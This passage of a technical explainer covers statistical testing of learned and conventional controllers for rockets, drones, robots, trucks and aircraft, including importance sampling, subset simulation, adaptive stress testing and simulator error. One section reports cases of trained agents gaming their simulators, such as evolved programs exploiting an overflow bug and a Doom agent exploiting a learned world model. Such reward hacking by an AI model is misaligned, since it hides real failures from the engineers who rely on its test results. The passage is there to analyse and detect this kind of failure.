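| 60 times | 742,000 km | 61.4% | No |

The spread of arrival states exceeded its limit while the arrival rate was still 100%, so a tester who recorded only arrivals would have noticed the problem much later. The margin of nearly 30 is a multiple of an expected disturbance so small that it had no visible effect on the flight, so even a disturbance thirty times larger may be modest. The sweep also doesn't test other errors, such as a weak engine.

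The same method also landed a simulated 55-tonne rocket, again with 100,000 rollouts for each distribution. With disturbances, the horizontal touchdown position had a standard deviation of 0.97 m for the bell-curve network, against a limit of 1 m. With so many rollouts, the sampling error is only about 2 mm, so the simulated rocket does meet the limit. The results don't include a success rate for individual landings. Only the average trajectory has to stay inside the approach corridor, so individual rockets could leave it without breaking a requirement.

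### One network or a training method

A Monte Carlo test measures only the one network it uses, even with 100,000 rollouts. Training starts from random weights and samples random conditions, so repeating it with a different seed produces a different network, which may perform better or worse.

Suppose engineers train five networks in the same way and test each in 100,000 rollouts, with these invented success rates: 97%, 96%, 93%, 98% and 91%. Each figure is accurate to within 0.2 points. The average is 95%, but the standard deviation between networks is 2.9 points. With only five networks, the 95% interval for the method's average is 95% ± 3.6 points. More rollouts would hardly narrow it, as the variance of the average shows:

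variance = τ²/m + (average of p(1 − p))/(mn)

Here m is the number of networks, n the number of rollouts for each, and τ the standard deviation of the true success probability p across training runs. Extra rollouts shrink only the second term, which is already tiny in this example. Reducing the first term requires training more networks.

Real studies often have too few networks to estimate τ. In Fabisch and colleagues' study, the three re-entry networks' scores differed by at most two flights in 100. Sampling alone would produce about that much spread, so the networks' true success rates may be equal or differ by a percentage point or two.

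How much this matters depends on the claim. A rocket carries one fixed network, so the interval for that network is the right one for its flight. Showing that reinforcement learning works better than cloning requires testing several networks trained by each method. The spacecraft comparison tested one of each per mission, described as the best found, so strictly its table compares particular networks rather than training methods. Engineers face the same problem whenever the vehicle changes and they retrain the network. Recalculating a PID controller's gains from the same formulas gives the same answer every time, but retraining can give a different network, which needs a new test campaign.

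### Picking the best of twenty

Training runs differ, so it makes sense to train several networks and keep the best, but reporting the score used to choose that network is a mistake.

Suppose 20 networks each have a true success probability of 95%, and each gets 100 rollouts. They will average 5 failures, but some will be lucky. To find how many failures the luckiest network has, let F be the number of failures for one network. The luckiest has more than k failures only if all 20 do, which has probability P(F > k)²⁰. Adding these probabilities up gives the expected number:

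P(F > 0)²⁰ + P(F > 1)²⁰ + P(F > 2)²⁰ + … = 0.888 + 0.470 + 0.081 + 0.003 + … ≈ 1.44

So the best-scoring network will have a success rate of about 98.6% on average, although it is no better than the others. In 11% of such comparisons, at least one network has a perfect score, and the Wilson interval for 100 out of 100 starts at 96.3%, above the true value. The interval is wrong because it assumes that the tester chose the network before seeing its results.

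Larger campaigns reduce the bias. With 1,000 rollouts each, the best of the 20 would average about 96.3%, and with 10,000 about 95.4%. Rerunning the winner under new random conditions removes the bias and brings its expected success rate back to 95%, even if the new campaign is small. But if the tester dislikes the new result and goes back for the runner-up, that is another round of selection, and it reintroduces the bias.

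If the networks really differ, picking the best is still useful because the winner is probably better than average, but its score will tend to be too high.

There are often more candidates than there appear to be. Many training programs test the network at regular intervals and save the version with the best score, so a single training run may contain hundreds of candidates. Engineers may also have tried several reward functions and kept the one that gave the best result.

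### Flaws that training can exploit

Testing on fresh rollouts won't reveal a simulator bug that makes the task easier if the test uses the same simulator as training. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, whether the score comes from good flying or from the bug. A controller that learned to rely on the bug will therefore succeed in the test too.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes Robert Feldt's 1997 search for a program to brake aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the program sets the pressure on two drums that slow it down. Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes programs at random and keeps those that score best. Almost at once, it produced programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. These programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to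 store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot, although the forces on a real aircraft would have been extreme.

A Monte Carlo campaign in Feldt's simulator could easily have confirmed the excellent result, and more rollouts would only have narrowed the confidence interval. Randomising the aircraft's mass might not have helped either, since the controller could also exploit the bug with heavy aircraft. Feldt found the bug because the scores looked too good for such a hard problem.

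Simulator flaws also affect tests of conventional controllers. The X-33 simulation recorded a landing in run 492, although the real vehicle would probably have broken up before landing. But nobody had selected the X-33's controller for producing such runs. A learning algorithm would have made such runs common if they had earned a higher reward in training.

A learned controller has more to exploit when the simulator is also a neural network. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment with the video game Doom, in which a player has to dodge fireballs. The researchers trained one network to imitate the game and a second to play inside the imitation. The second network learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from firing at all, which is impossible in the real game. Making the imitation more random reduced the problem. In *Recurrent World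 Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) report that a player trained in the more random version survived for 918 time steps there and 1,092 in the real game, where the target was 750.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested a similar system for a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Singh trained controllers inside 33 learned simulators and then ran them in a separate physics simulation. Every simulator that Singh had trained from scratch produced controllers that fell or stood still. The only controllers that walked came from the original developers' published simulator, its two most lightly compressed copies, and copies that Singh had fine-tuned very briefly. Singh built the physics simulation by hand and used no real robot, so errors in that simulation may explain some of the failures. But walking in it was possible, since the original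 developers' controller walked well there.

Part of the explanation may be how the learned simulator detects falls. It uses a separate network trained on recorded states, never on the simulator's own predictions. Singh trained most of the simulators on 200 seconds of walking that included no falls. A simulator trained this way could report no falls for almost any controller, so the failures don't necessarily mean that training exploited a particular flaw.

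Simulators that predicted motion more accurately did not reliably produce working controllers. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the published simulator on new data, and all 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but controllers trained in 13 of them failed. A more promising check was to take a controller already known to walk and run it in each simulator, which ranked the simulators well in a secondary test.

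The most direct check is to repeat the campaign in a simulator not used for training. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026), a network that steers a small drone through moving gaps succeeded 99.3% of the time in its training simulator and 81% in a more detailed one. The researchers had not used the detailed simulator to choose between saved networks, so selection did not inflate the 81%. They attribute the drop mainly to differences in the dynamics, noise in the drone's perception and the way the gap moves. Tests in the training simulator alone could not have revealed the drop, whether or not the network was exploiting a flaw in that simulator.

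### The case for learned controllers

Learned and conventional control differ less sharply than they appear to in the table of the two traditions. Engineers calculate stability margins from a linear approximation near the planned flight. These margins work well for a PID controller, but they are much less informative about guidance that switches engines on and off, reaches actuator limits or calculates a new trajectory in mid-flight. So engineers also have to test this kind of conventional guidance by simulation.

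Chaudhary and colleagues compared their network with a conventional method of this kind. The method's designers had calculated the 95th percentile of its fuel use as 13.37 km/s. They then ran 100,000 rollouts, which gave 13.40 km/s and were needed to confirm that the approximation was good. The network's 95th percentile was 12.66 km/s, 5.5% lower than the conventional method's simulated value.

Learned controllers also need little computation to run. Training the Earth–Mars network took about 10 hours, but each decision afterwards requires only one pass through a small network, whereas optimisation-based guidance may have to solve a problem at every step of every rollout. Where the controller would otherwise use much of the computing time, a network makes it practical to run much larger campaigns, test at many noise levels and run fresh rollouts after selection. It saves little time when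 the vehicle model is the slow part.

A learned controller is not necessarily opaque. In the Earth–Mars design, the network's output includes an ordinary matrix of feedback gains. Engineers could record those gains along the planned flight and use them in a linear covariance analysis, as they would with a conventional controller. Chaudhary and colleagues still describe their guarantees as "empirical rather than analytic", because they rely on rollouts to show that the requirements hold.

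Comparisons between learned and conventional controllers can be unfair to the conventional one. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier quadrotor studies and found that researchers had often optimised the network for the exact task but hand-tuned the conventional controller's gains for hovering. In some cases, only the network had information about the path ahead. When both controllers had the same information and objective, and an automatic search set the conventional controller's eight gains, the network's advantage was much smaller than in earlier reports. The network recovered faster from disturbances and did better in agile flight, while the conventional controller settled closer to its target and did better in slower flight.

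## How are failures found and counted when ordinary sampling misses them?

A fast network makes larger campaigns practical, but some failures are still too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. Measuring a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% takes about 100 million ordinary rollouts. At 15 minutes per flight, the speed of the X-33 simulation, one computer would need about 2,850 years. Even a rough estimate takes many rollouts. Garnier (2020) shows in *Rare event simulation* that the standard error of an estimated failure probability q is larger than q until the number of rollouts exceeds 1/q.

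When ordinary sampling misses failures, testers can make failures artificially common and then correct the count. They can also search for examples of failure without estimating its probability.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a severe gust occurs in one rollout in a thousand, and the controller sometimes fails when it does. A tester changes the simulator so that the gust occurs in half of all rollouts, runs 1,000 of them, and sees 40 failures, all with the gust. Because the gust is 500 times as common as it should be, each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure probability is 40/500/1,000, or 8 in 100,000. An ordinary campaign of the same size would have included about one such gust.

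This correction is called *importance sampling*. Let f(x) be the probability density of conditions x under the test distribution, and g(x) their density under the *proposal*, the distribution that the tester actually samples from. Let I(x) be 1 if the rollout fails and 0 if it succeeds. Multiplying and dividing by g(x) gives

q = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = ∫ I(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · g(x) dx

The second integral is an average over draws from the proposal, in which each failure counts with the *importance weight* w(x) = f(x)/g(x). The estimate from n rollouts is therefore

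q̂ = [I(x₁)w(x₁) + I(x₂)w(x₂) + … + I(xₙ)w(xₙ)] / n

The weighted estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every failing condition, but how much it varies depends on the proposal. An ideal proposal would draw only failing conditions, in proportion to their probability under the test distribution. Every weight would then equal the failure probability q, so a single rollout would give the exact answer. Testers can't build this proposal without already knowing which conditions fail, but they can try to approximate it.

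For a case with a known answer, let the strength of a gust follow a standard normal distribution, and let the controller fail whenever it exceeds 5. The exact failure probability is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, so 10,000 ordinary draws would almost certainly contain no failures. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred at 5 instead, about half the draws are failures, with weights of

w(x) = e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−5)²/2) = e^(12.5 − 5x)

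A gust of exactly 5 counts as 3.7 millionths of a failure, and a gust of 6 counts about 1/150 as much. The average of the squared weighted outcomes is e²⁵ · P(gust > 10), or 6.68q². Subtracting q² gives a variance of 5.68q² per draw, so the relative error after 10,000 draws is √5.68/100, or 2.4%. Ordinary sampling would need about 6 billion draws to reach the same relative error.

### When the proposal misses a failure

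Suppose the controller also fails in gusts from the other side, whenever the strength is below −3. This happens in 0.135% of ordinary draws, but a proposal centred at 5 produces such a gust less than once in a million billion draws. The tester would still get a failure probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ with an estimated error of 2.4%, although the true probability is about 4,700 times higher. The error estimate doesn't reflect the missed failures because the tester calculates it from the draws, and none of them fell in that region.

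Ten thousand ordinary rollouts would have contained about 13 of the missed failures. A common safeguard is therefore the *defensive mixture*, which takes a share α of the draws from the specialised proposal and the rest from the test distribution, whose density is f(x). The mixture's density is never less than (1 − α) · f(x), so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With half the draws from each source, a failure that the proposal was unlikely to draw counts at most double.

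Proposals built by machine learning are especially prone to this problem. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) points out that someone has to certify how well such a proposal covers the failures. Its method samples from the original distribution instead and uses a trained classifier only to reduce the estimate's variance. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

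Long rollouts cause another difficulty because a rollout's weight is the product of the weights at every time step. Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket flies for about 1,560 frames, each with a new random number for the turbulence. Shifting each number by a tenth of a standard deviation would typically spread the rollouts' weights by a factor of about 50 in either direction, so a few rollouts can dominate the estimate.

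*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to test a neural network that steers a simulated four-legged robot over bumps and hollows. A second, smaller network predicted which terrain was most likely to make the robot fail, and the simulator used such terrain more often. After weighting the results to correct for this bias, 119,990 rollouts gave a failure probability of 3.58 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about 43 failures in that many rollouts, while the biased sampling produced at least 681. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate would have been about 16 times too high.

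A hardware test used 50 weighted trials of a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how uneven the weights are, and equals the number of trials if all the weights are equal. Here it was only 12.4. The estimated failure rate of the original controller was 11%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 17%.

### A guarantee for weighted estimates

Weighted outcomes are not simply 0 or 1, so the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals don't apply to them. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit that holds for any finite number of rollouts, provided that the tester uses a defensive mixture. With confidence 1 − β,

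q ≤ q̂ + √(2V · ln(2/β)/n) + 7 · ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)(1 − α))

where V is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the campaign. A good proposal makes V small, which shrinks the middle term. The last term covers the largest weight that could have occurred.

They tested the limit on a simulated quadrotor that had a conventional controller and had to stay between two heights. A statistical model first learned which region of starting states led to violations, and 15% of the draws then came from that region. The region missed some failures, but the ordinary draws covered those. After a million rollouts, the limit on the failure probability was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from ordinary sampling and a true value of about 0.0137.

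That is an improvement, but a failure rate of 1.4% is not rare, and the formula helps less when failures are. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/n, nearly three times the 3/n bound from ordinary sampling with no observed failures. Showing that the failure probability is below one in a million would take at least 8.6 million rollouts, however good the proposal distribution is. At that level, the method saves rollouts over ordinary sampling only if the true failure probability is fairly close to the one-in-a-million limit.

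### The cross-entropy method

In the gust example, we knew where to centre the proposal. The *cross-entropy method* finds the centre by trial, using a score that shows how close each rollout came to failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft. Corso and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Choose a family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean, and start near the test distribution.
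2. Draw a batch of conditions, run the rollouts and keep the worst few, usually between 1% and 20%.
3. Fit the proposal to those rollouts, using importance weights to correct for how they were drawn.
4. Repeat until the worst group consists of actual failures.
5. Draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and calculate the weighted estimate.

If the method keeps the worst 10% of each batch and adjusts only the mean, then with large batches the mean of the gust proposal moves from 0 to 1.76, 3.32, 4.80 and then 5.19. The final proposal is about as good as the one we chose by hand. The early batches contain no failures, but the method can still move the mean toward their near misses.

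The probability that the cross-entropy method returns is only as reliable as the chosen family of distributions. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate groups of failures tends to be centered between them. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports a similar problem in a simulated driving scenario, where the cross-entropy method produced too few of the failures at the two edges and too many of a rare kind in the middle.

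If each simulation is slow, testers can first fit a quick approximate model to a small number of runs and use it to shape the proposal distribution, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). For learned controllers, testers can also use earlier versions of the network, saved during training, as Uesato and colleagues did in work summarised by Corso and colleagues. These versions fail much more often than the finished network, and often in related ways, so testers can train a model on their results to predict which conditions are dangerous.

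When the same conditions x can lead to either success or failure, the best sampling distribution is proportional to f(x) · √P(x), where f(x) is how common the conditions are and P(x) is their chance of causing failure. Conditions with a 1% chance of failure then get a tenth as many rollouts as equally common conditions that always cause failure, whereas sampling in proportion to f(x) · P(x) would give them a hundredth. This helps keep common conditions that only occasionally cause failure from being neglected. It doesn't help with a kind of failure that only the finished network has if the model used to estimate P(x) assigns those conditions almost no chance of failure.

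### Subset simulation

*Subset simulation*, also called multilevel splitting, breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. A gust above 5 must also be above 1.28, which 10% of gusts are. Of those, 10% are above 2.33, and of those, 10% are above 3.09. After six such steps, the threshold is 4.75, and 28.7% of the gusts above 4.75 are also above 5. Multiplying the shares gives the failure probability:

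q = 0.1⁶ × 0.287 = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷

In practice, the tester has to find the thresholds during testing. The tester runs, say, 1,000 ordinary rollouts, scores them and keeps the worst 100. The mildest score among those 100 becomes the first threshold. The program copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, then makes small random changes to the conditions of each copy and reruns it. It rejects any change that makes a rollout milder than the threshold, and accepts the others at a rate that keeps the conditions in the same proportions as in the test distribution. The worst 100 of the new set give the next threshold, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

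With seven stages and one round of changes per stage, this takes about 7,000 rollouts. If all the samples were independent, the relative error would be 24%, and ordinary sampling would need about 62 million rollouts to match that. The real error is larger because copies of the same rollout resemble each other. More rounds of changes reduce the resemblance but require more rollouts.

Subset simulation returns a failure probability and a set of failures. It doesn't require the tester to choose a family of distributions, and Corso and colleagues report that it works better than the cross-entropy method when there are many uncertain quantities. But its results depend heavily on the score. If a tester scored rocket landings by distance from the pad, the search would keep the rockets that drifted far away and discard those that came down in the centre leaning at 50°, even though a success criterion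 with a tilt limit would count those as failures.

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented 17 research papers on testing self-driving cars to 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the number of quantities in a realistic traffic scenario remained a serious obstacle.

### Adaptive stress testing

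*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. It trains an opponent to make the controller fail, while the controller stays fixed. At each time step, the opponent picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward, and the controller responds.

The opponent's reward has two parts. At every step, it receives the logarithm of the probability density of the disturbance it picked, so less likely disturbances give a lower reward. If the rollout ends without a failure, it also receives a large penalty, which grows with the distance by which the vehicle avoided the collision. The logarithms sum to the log-density of the whole sequence, so among sequences that cause a failure, the most likely one has the highest total reward.

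Suppose a vehicle leaves the road if the gusts over five time steps add up to 5 standard deviations. A single gust of 5 reduces the reward by 5²/2 = 12.5, while five gusts of 1 in the same direction reduce it by 5 × 1²/2 = 2.5. The second sequence is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times more likely, so training should lead the opponent to it, though an engineer thinking of extreme gusts might never have tried it.

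Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate how probable failure is. The failure probability is a sum over every disturbance sequence that causes a failure, and the density of the most likely one is little help in estimating that sum. The share of rollouts in which the opponent succeeds only measures how well it has learned to cause failures. But a tester who records the probability with which the opponent chose each disturbance can use the opponent as the proposal distribution for importance sampling, and so estimate the failure probability. Lipkis and Agogino combine adaptive stress testing and importance sampling this way.

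### Diffusion-based failure sampling

An opponent trained to find the most likely failure may keep finding the same kind. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* is designed to find a variety of failures. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into realistic sequences of disturbances through many small corrections.

The tester starts with sequences from the test distribution, runs them and scores each by how close it came to a failure. The diffusion model trains on the most dangerous sequences and their scores. The model then generates sequences for a more dangerous score, the tester runs those, and the cycle repeats until many of them cause failures. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), the results matched the true distribution of failures better than those of earlier methods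 on five test problems, the largest with 1,200 random quantities.

The output is a varied set of failures in roughly the proportions in which they would occur. Engineers can use it to see which kinds of failure are more common than others, but not how often the controller fails overall.

### A commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried these two searches on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied both to the software of a commercial self-driving truck. The truck's path planner uses rules and optimisation instead of a neural network, but both searches only require running the software, so they work the same way on a learned controller.

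In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The size of the errors comes from a safety specification and grows with distance. At 50 m, their standard deviation along the road is 2 m.

| Method | Training episodes | Test episodes | Test episodes with a collision | Average log-density of the errors |
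|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | None | 2,000 | 0% | Not applicable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The ordinary campaign ran for 26 hours and found no collisions. By the rule of three, this puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision probability in this scenario. The other two results are consistent with that bound because both searches targeted errors that cause collisions.

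The last column shows that the errors behind the opponent's collisions were much less likely than those behind the diffusion model's, even though the opponent's reward favoured likely errors. Differences in episode length may explain part of the gap. Errors to the left caused the collisions, but the opponent often pushed the estimate to the right first, which had no benefit. Its failures fell into three groups, and Warner and colleagues describe the method as prone to settling on a single pattern.

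The diffusion model found only nine collisions in its 300 test episodes, but they were more varied and more plausible. Avoiding four of them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which the truck can't do. The planner could have prevented the other five, so engineers can learn most from those.

Warner and colleagues also averaged similar error sequences from the adaptive stress test into a few typical patterns. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried, which suggests that the failures did not depend on one exact sequence of errors.

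### Aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers working on collision avoidance need both the probability of failure and examples of failures. Regulators judge these systems by how much they reduce the chance of a near-collision, and Katz and colleagues note that if this chance is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of ordinary encounters. Engineers therefore generate more of the encounters that are likely to end in a near-collision, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. They have used the cross-entropy method to improve the distribution they sample from, because choosing a good one by hand is difficult.

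Engineers traditionally looked for weaknesses by manually varying climb rates, accelerations and miss distances to create difficult encounters. Adaptive stress testing automated this search for ACAS X, one of its first applications. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the search chose a seed for the random number generator at each step, and the simulator used it to draw the disturbance from its usual distribution. The search built a tree of these seeds and spent more simulations on the branches that had brought the aircraft closest together. A list of seeds is enough to reproduce an encounter exactly.

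### What a search result proves

A single failure found by any of these methods proves that the controller can fail in the simulator, under conditions the tester can write down and repeat. But it may not show a fault in the controller.

Some failures are unavoidable, like four of the truck's nine collisions. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most critical-situation tests ignore the vehicle's physical limits, and so reject systems for failing tests that no system could pass. Before blaming the controller, a tester should check whether any controller could have avoided the failure. An error in the simulator may also cause the failure, as Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*.

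A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret, because the result can depend heavily on the search's settings. In short trial runs for the truck study, Warner and colleagues changed only the learning rate, which controls how fast the opponent adapts. The opponent caused collisions in 96% of episodes at a learning rate of 0.0003, but in only 3% at 0.001. A tester who had tried only 0.001 could have concluded that the truck was much harder to crash than it was. One way to check a search is to run it first on a weaker version of the controller with known failures.

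A controller that passes the hardest tests may still fail easier ones. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available autopilots and found that most handled a difficult situation but failed in a milder one. This is a particular concern for neural networks, whose behaviour can change abruptly between similar conditions. A search that uses near misses to find failures could overlook an isolated failure among safe conditions.

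If n rollouts are drawn from the test distribution and none fails, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A search for failures that finds none gives no such limit, because the tester doesn't know how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. But if a share 1 − α of the search's n draws comes from the test distribution and no rollout fails, the failure probability is below about 3/((1 − α)n) with the same confidence. For 10,000 rollouts, half of them from the test distribution, that limit is 0.06%.

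## What happens when the simulator or the assumed uncertainties are wrong?

The limits on failure probability in the earlier sections hold inside the simulator, under the test distribution that the engineers chose. In a real flight, the weather and the factory set the conditions, and real physics decides the outcome. Let f(x) be the assumed probability density of conditions x, and r(x) the true one. Let I_sim(x) be 1 if the controller fails in simulation under those conditions, and I_real(x) be 1 if it fails in reality. A campaign estimates

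q_sim = ∫ I_sim(x) f(x) dx

but the operator needs to know

q_real = ∫ I_real(x) r(x) dx

A controller's success rate in simulation can differ from its success rate in real flight for three reasons. The campaign may use *wrong probabilities*, covering the right conditions in the wrong proportions. In Chowdhury and Joshi's campaign, for example, the mean wind exceeded 1.2 units per frame in 3% of rollouts, but at a stormy launch site it might do so on 10% of flights. The campaign may also have *missing conditions*, which occur in real flights but never in the tests. The rocket's thrust never fell more than 6% below nominal in their campaign, so no rollout tested a shortfall of 8%. Finally, the simulator may have *model error*, computing the wrong outcome even for the right conditions, perhaps because it leaves out the propellant sloshing in the tanks.

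### Wrong probabilities

A tester who knows the true probabilities can reweight the results, as with the rocket's weather bands. More often, the tester has only a rough idea of how wrong the assumed distribution might be. Two bounds then limit how far off the estimated success rate can be, provided that the simulator itself is right.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, as *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it. Failure is one such event, so

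|q_real − q_sim| ≤ TV(f, r)

Suppose wind speed is normally distributed, and its true mean is a tenth of a standard deviation higher than the tester assumed. The total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions is then 4.0%, so the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by at most 4.0 percentage points. After 100,000 rollouts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the simulated failure probability, but the bound on the real one is 4.0%, more than a thousand times higher.

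This bound is usually far too pessimistic because it does not account for how rare the failures were in simulation. Even if every failure occurred in the strongest winds, where the shift does the most harm, the failure probability would rise only from 0.0030% to 0.0046%.

The other bound compares the two densities directly. If the true density is never more than K times the assumed one, then

q_real = ∫ I(x) r(x) dx ≤ ∫ I(x) · K · f(x) dx = K · q_sim

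so the failure probability can grow at most K-fold. This keeps a small probability small if K is modest, but K grows quickly with the number of uncertain parameters. Suppose there are ten independent parameters, and the true density of each is at most 1.5 times the assumed one. The joint density is the product of the ten, so K = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The limit of 0.003% becomes 0.17%, which is one flight in 580 instead of one in 33,000.

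The real failure probability reaches that limit only if all the failures lie where all ten true densities are 50% higher than the assumed ones. If only two of the ten parameters affect whether the controller fails, the other eight drop out of the calculation, so K is 2.25 and the limit is 0.0067%. Finding out which parameters matter and measuring those more carefully therefore helps a lot.

More rollouts narrow the interval around q_sim, but they don't change K or the total variation distance, so the limit on q_real can never fall below K times q_sim. Running 5.8 million rollouts without a failure would bring the limit back to 0.003%, but only if the tester's value of K is right, which rollouts cannot check. If a controller fails often, even a fairly small K makes the bound useless. At the rocket's failure rate of 3.3%, any K above 30 allows a failure probability of 100%.

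### Missing conditions

No finite K exists if the true density is positive anywhere the assumed density is zero. The total variation bound still holds, but it amounts to assuming that every untested condition causes a failure. If 1% of real flights fall outside the tested range and the rest follow the test distribution, the failure probability may be up to one percentage point higher than in simulation. The tester also has to know this share, which is hard to estimate for conditions that nobody thought of.

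Simulations can also omit conditions when a project changes its plans. In 2023, a Moon lander built by the Japanese company ispace crashed after its software miscalculated its altitude on the final approach. The company had changed the landing site after completing its critical design review in February 2021. It had run many landing simulations, but they did not adequately represent the lunar surroundings along the route.

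Extrapolating beyond the tested range requires an assumption about how quickly performance changes. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, so it stays finite even if the two do not overlap. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) uses it to seek guarantees for learned controllers whose operating conditions differ from those in training. Suppose the real wind is always 0.1 units per frame stronger than assumed, and each extra unit of wind moves the touchdown point by at most 20 units. The average distance from the pad can then grow by at most 2 units. These assumptions do not limit the drop in success rate in the same way, because a slightly stronger wind can turn a landing into a crash.

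### Choosing a distribution without data

Engineers often know the range of a parameter but not how likely each value is, so the distribution they choose can determine the result. Bai, Tempo and Fu, in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, point out that a tester could make the failure probability 0 or 1 by sampling only conditions where the controller succeeds or only those where it fails. They argue for the uniform distribution, which makes every value in the range equally likely.

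One of their two results is nearly true by definition: uniform draws directly measure what share of the box of possible parameter values leads to failure. The other is that uniform draws need the fewest samples to guarantee getting close to the worst performance in the box, wherever it lies. This assumes that performance changes at no more than a fixed rate as the parameters change. Any non-uniform distribution samples some part of the box less often, and the worst point might be there.

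Even the minimum number of draws needed can be impossibly large, because random draws rarely reach any one small region of the box of possible parameter values when many parameters vary. Bai and colleagues give a four-parameter example in which all 4,603 random draws produced a stable system, and they conclude with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the box is unstable. But their formula shows that the system loses stability when one parameter equals 0.01, very close to its expected value of 0. Random draws have practically no chance of hitting that exact value.

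A stronger argument for the uniform distribution is that it can be the most pessimistic choice. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, consider every distribution in which the errors are independent, errors of either sign are equally likely, and large errors are no more likely than small ones. Among these, the uniform distribution gives the lowest success probability if the set of successful conditions meets two requirements:

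- It is symmetric, so if one combination of errors succeeds, the combination with all signs reversed does too.
- It is convex, so if two combinations succeed, everything on the straight line between them does too.

Under these requirements, testing with uniform draws gives a cautious estimate for the whole family of distributions. Without them, the estimate can be too optimistic. Lagoa and Barmish describe a circuit that has two capacitors of uncertain value and must keep its output below 96.3 volts. It succeeds in 69% of uniform draws over the full ranges, but in only 49% of draws from narrower ranges around the centre. More precise manufacturing would make this circuit fail more often, because many of the bad combinations lie near the expected values.

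A rocket landing is rarely symmetric, since extra mass lengthens the stopping distance and missing mass shortens it. The tester can therefore run each draw twice, the second time with all the errors reversed, and count a success only if both runs succeed. The share of pairs that succeed is again a lower limit on the success rate for the whole family, and it is quite tight for reliable controllers. If 99% of single draws succeed, at least 98% of the pairs do. But the set of successful conditions must still be convex, which is hard to justify for a neural network, whose behaviour can change abruptly.

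The uniform distribution is also a less neutral way to represent ignorance than it seems. If a spring's stiffness lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and all stiffnesses are equally likely, the chance that it is below 0.5 is 50%. An engineer could just as well describe the spring by its softness, 1 divided by the stiffness, which lies between 1.25 and 5. If all softnesses are equally likely instead, the chance that the stiffness is below 0.5 is 80%.

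Combining many uniform distributions makes the problem worse. If ten independent errors are each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, their sum can be anything from −10 to 10, but it exceeds 5 in only about one draw in 400. A tester who knows only the ranges ends up nearly certain that the sum is moderate, entirely because of the assumption that the errors are uniform and independent.

### Probability bounds analysis

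*Probability bounds analysis* uses probabilities for quantities that vary randomly (aleatory uncertainty) and ranges for those that are uncertain from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), so nobody has to invent a distribution for the latter. It reports the lowest and highest failure probabilities that the ranges allow.

Suppose a rocket fails when a gust exceeds 3 + 10d standard deviations, where d is the error in engine thrust as a fraction of nominal, and the engineers know only that d lies between −0.06 and 0.06. The rocket fails on 0.82% of flights with the weakest engine and 0.016% with the strongest. An ordinary Monte Carlo campaign that draws d uniformly would give 0.22%. But the rocket has one engine with a fixed d, so its failure probability could be nearly four times that. Probability bounds analysis would give the full range, from 0.016% to 0.82%.

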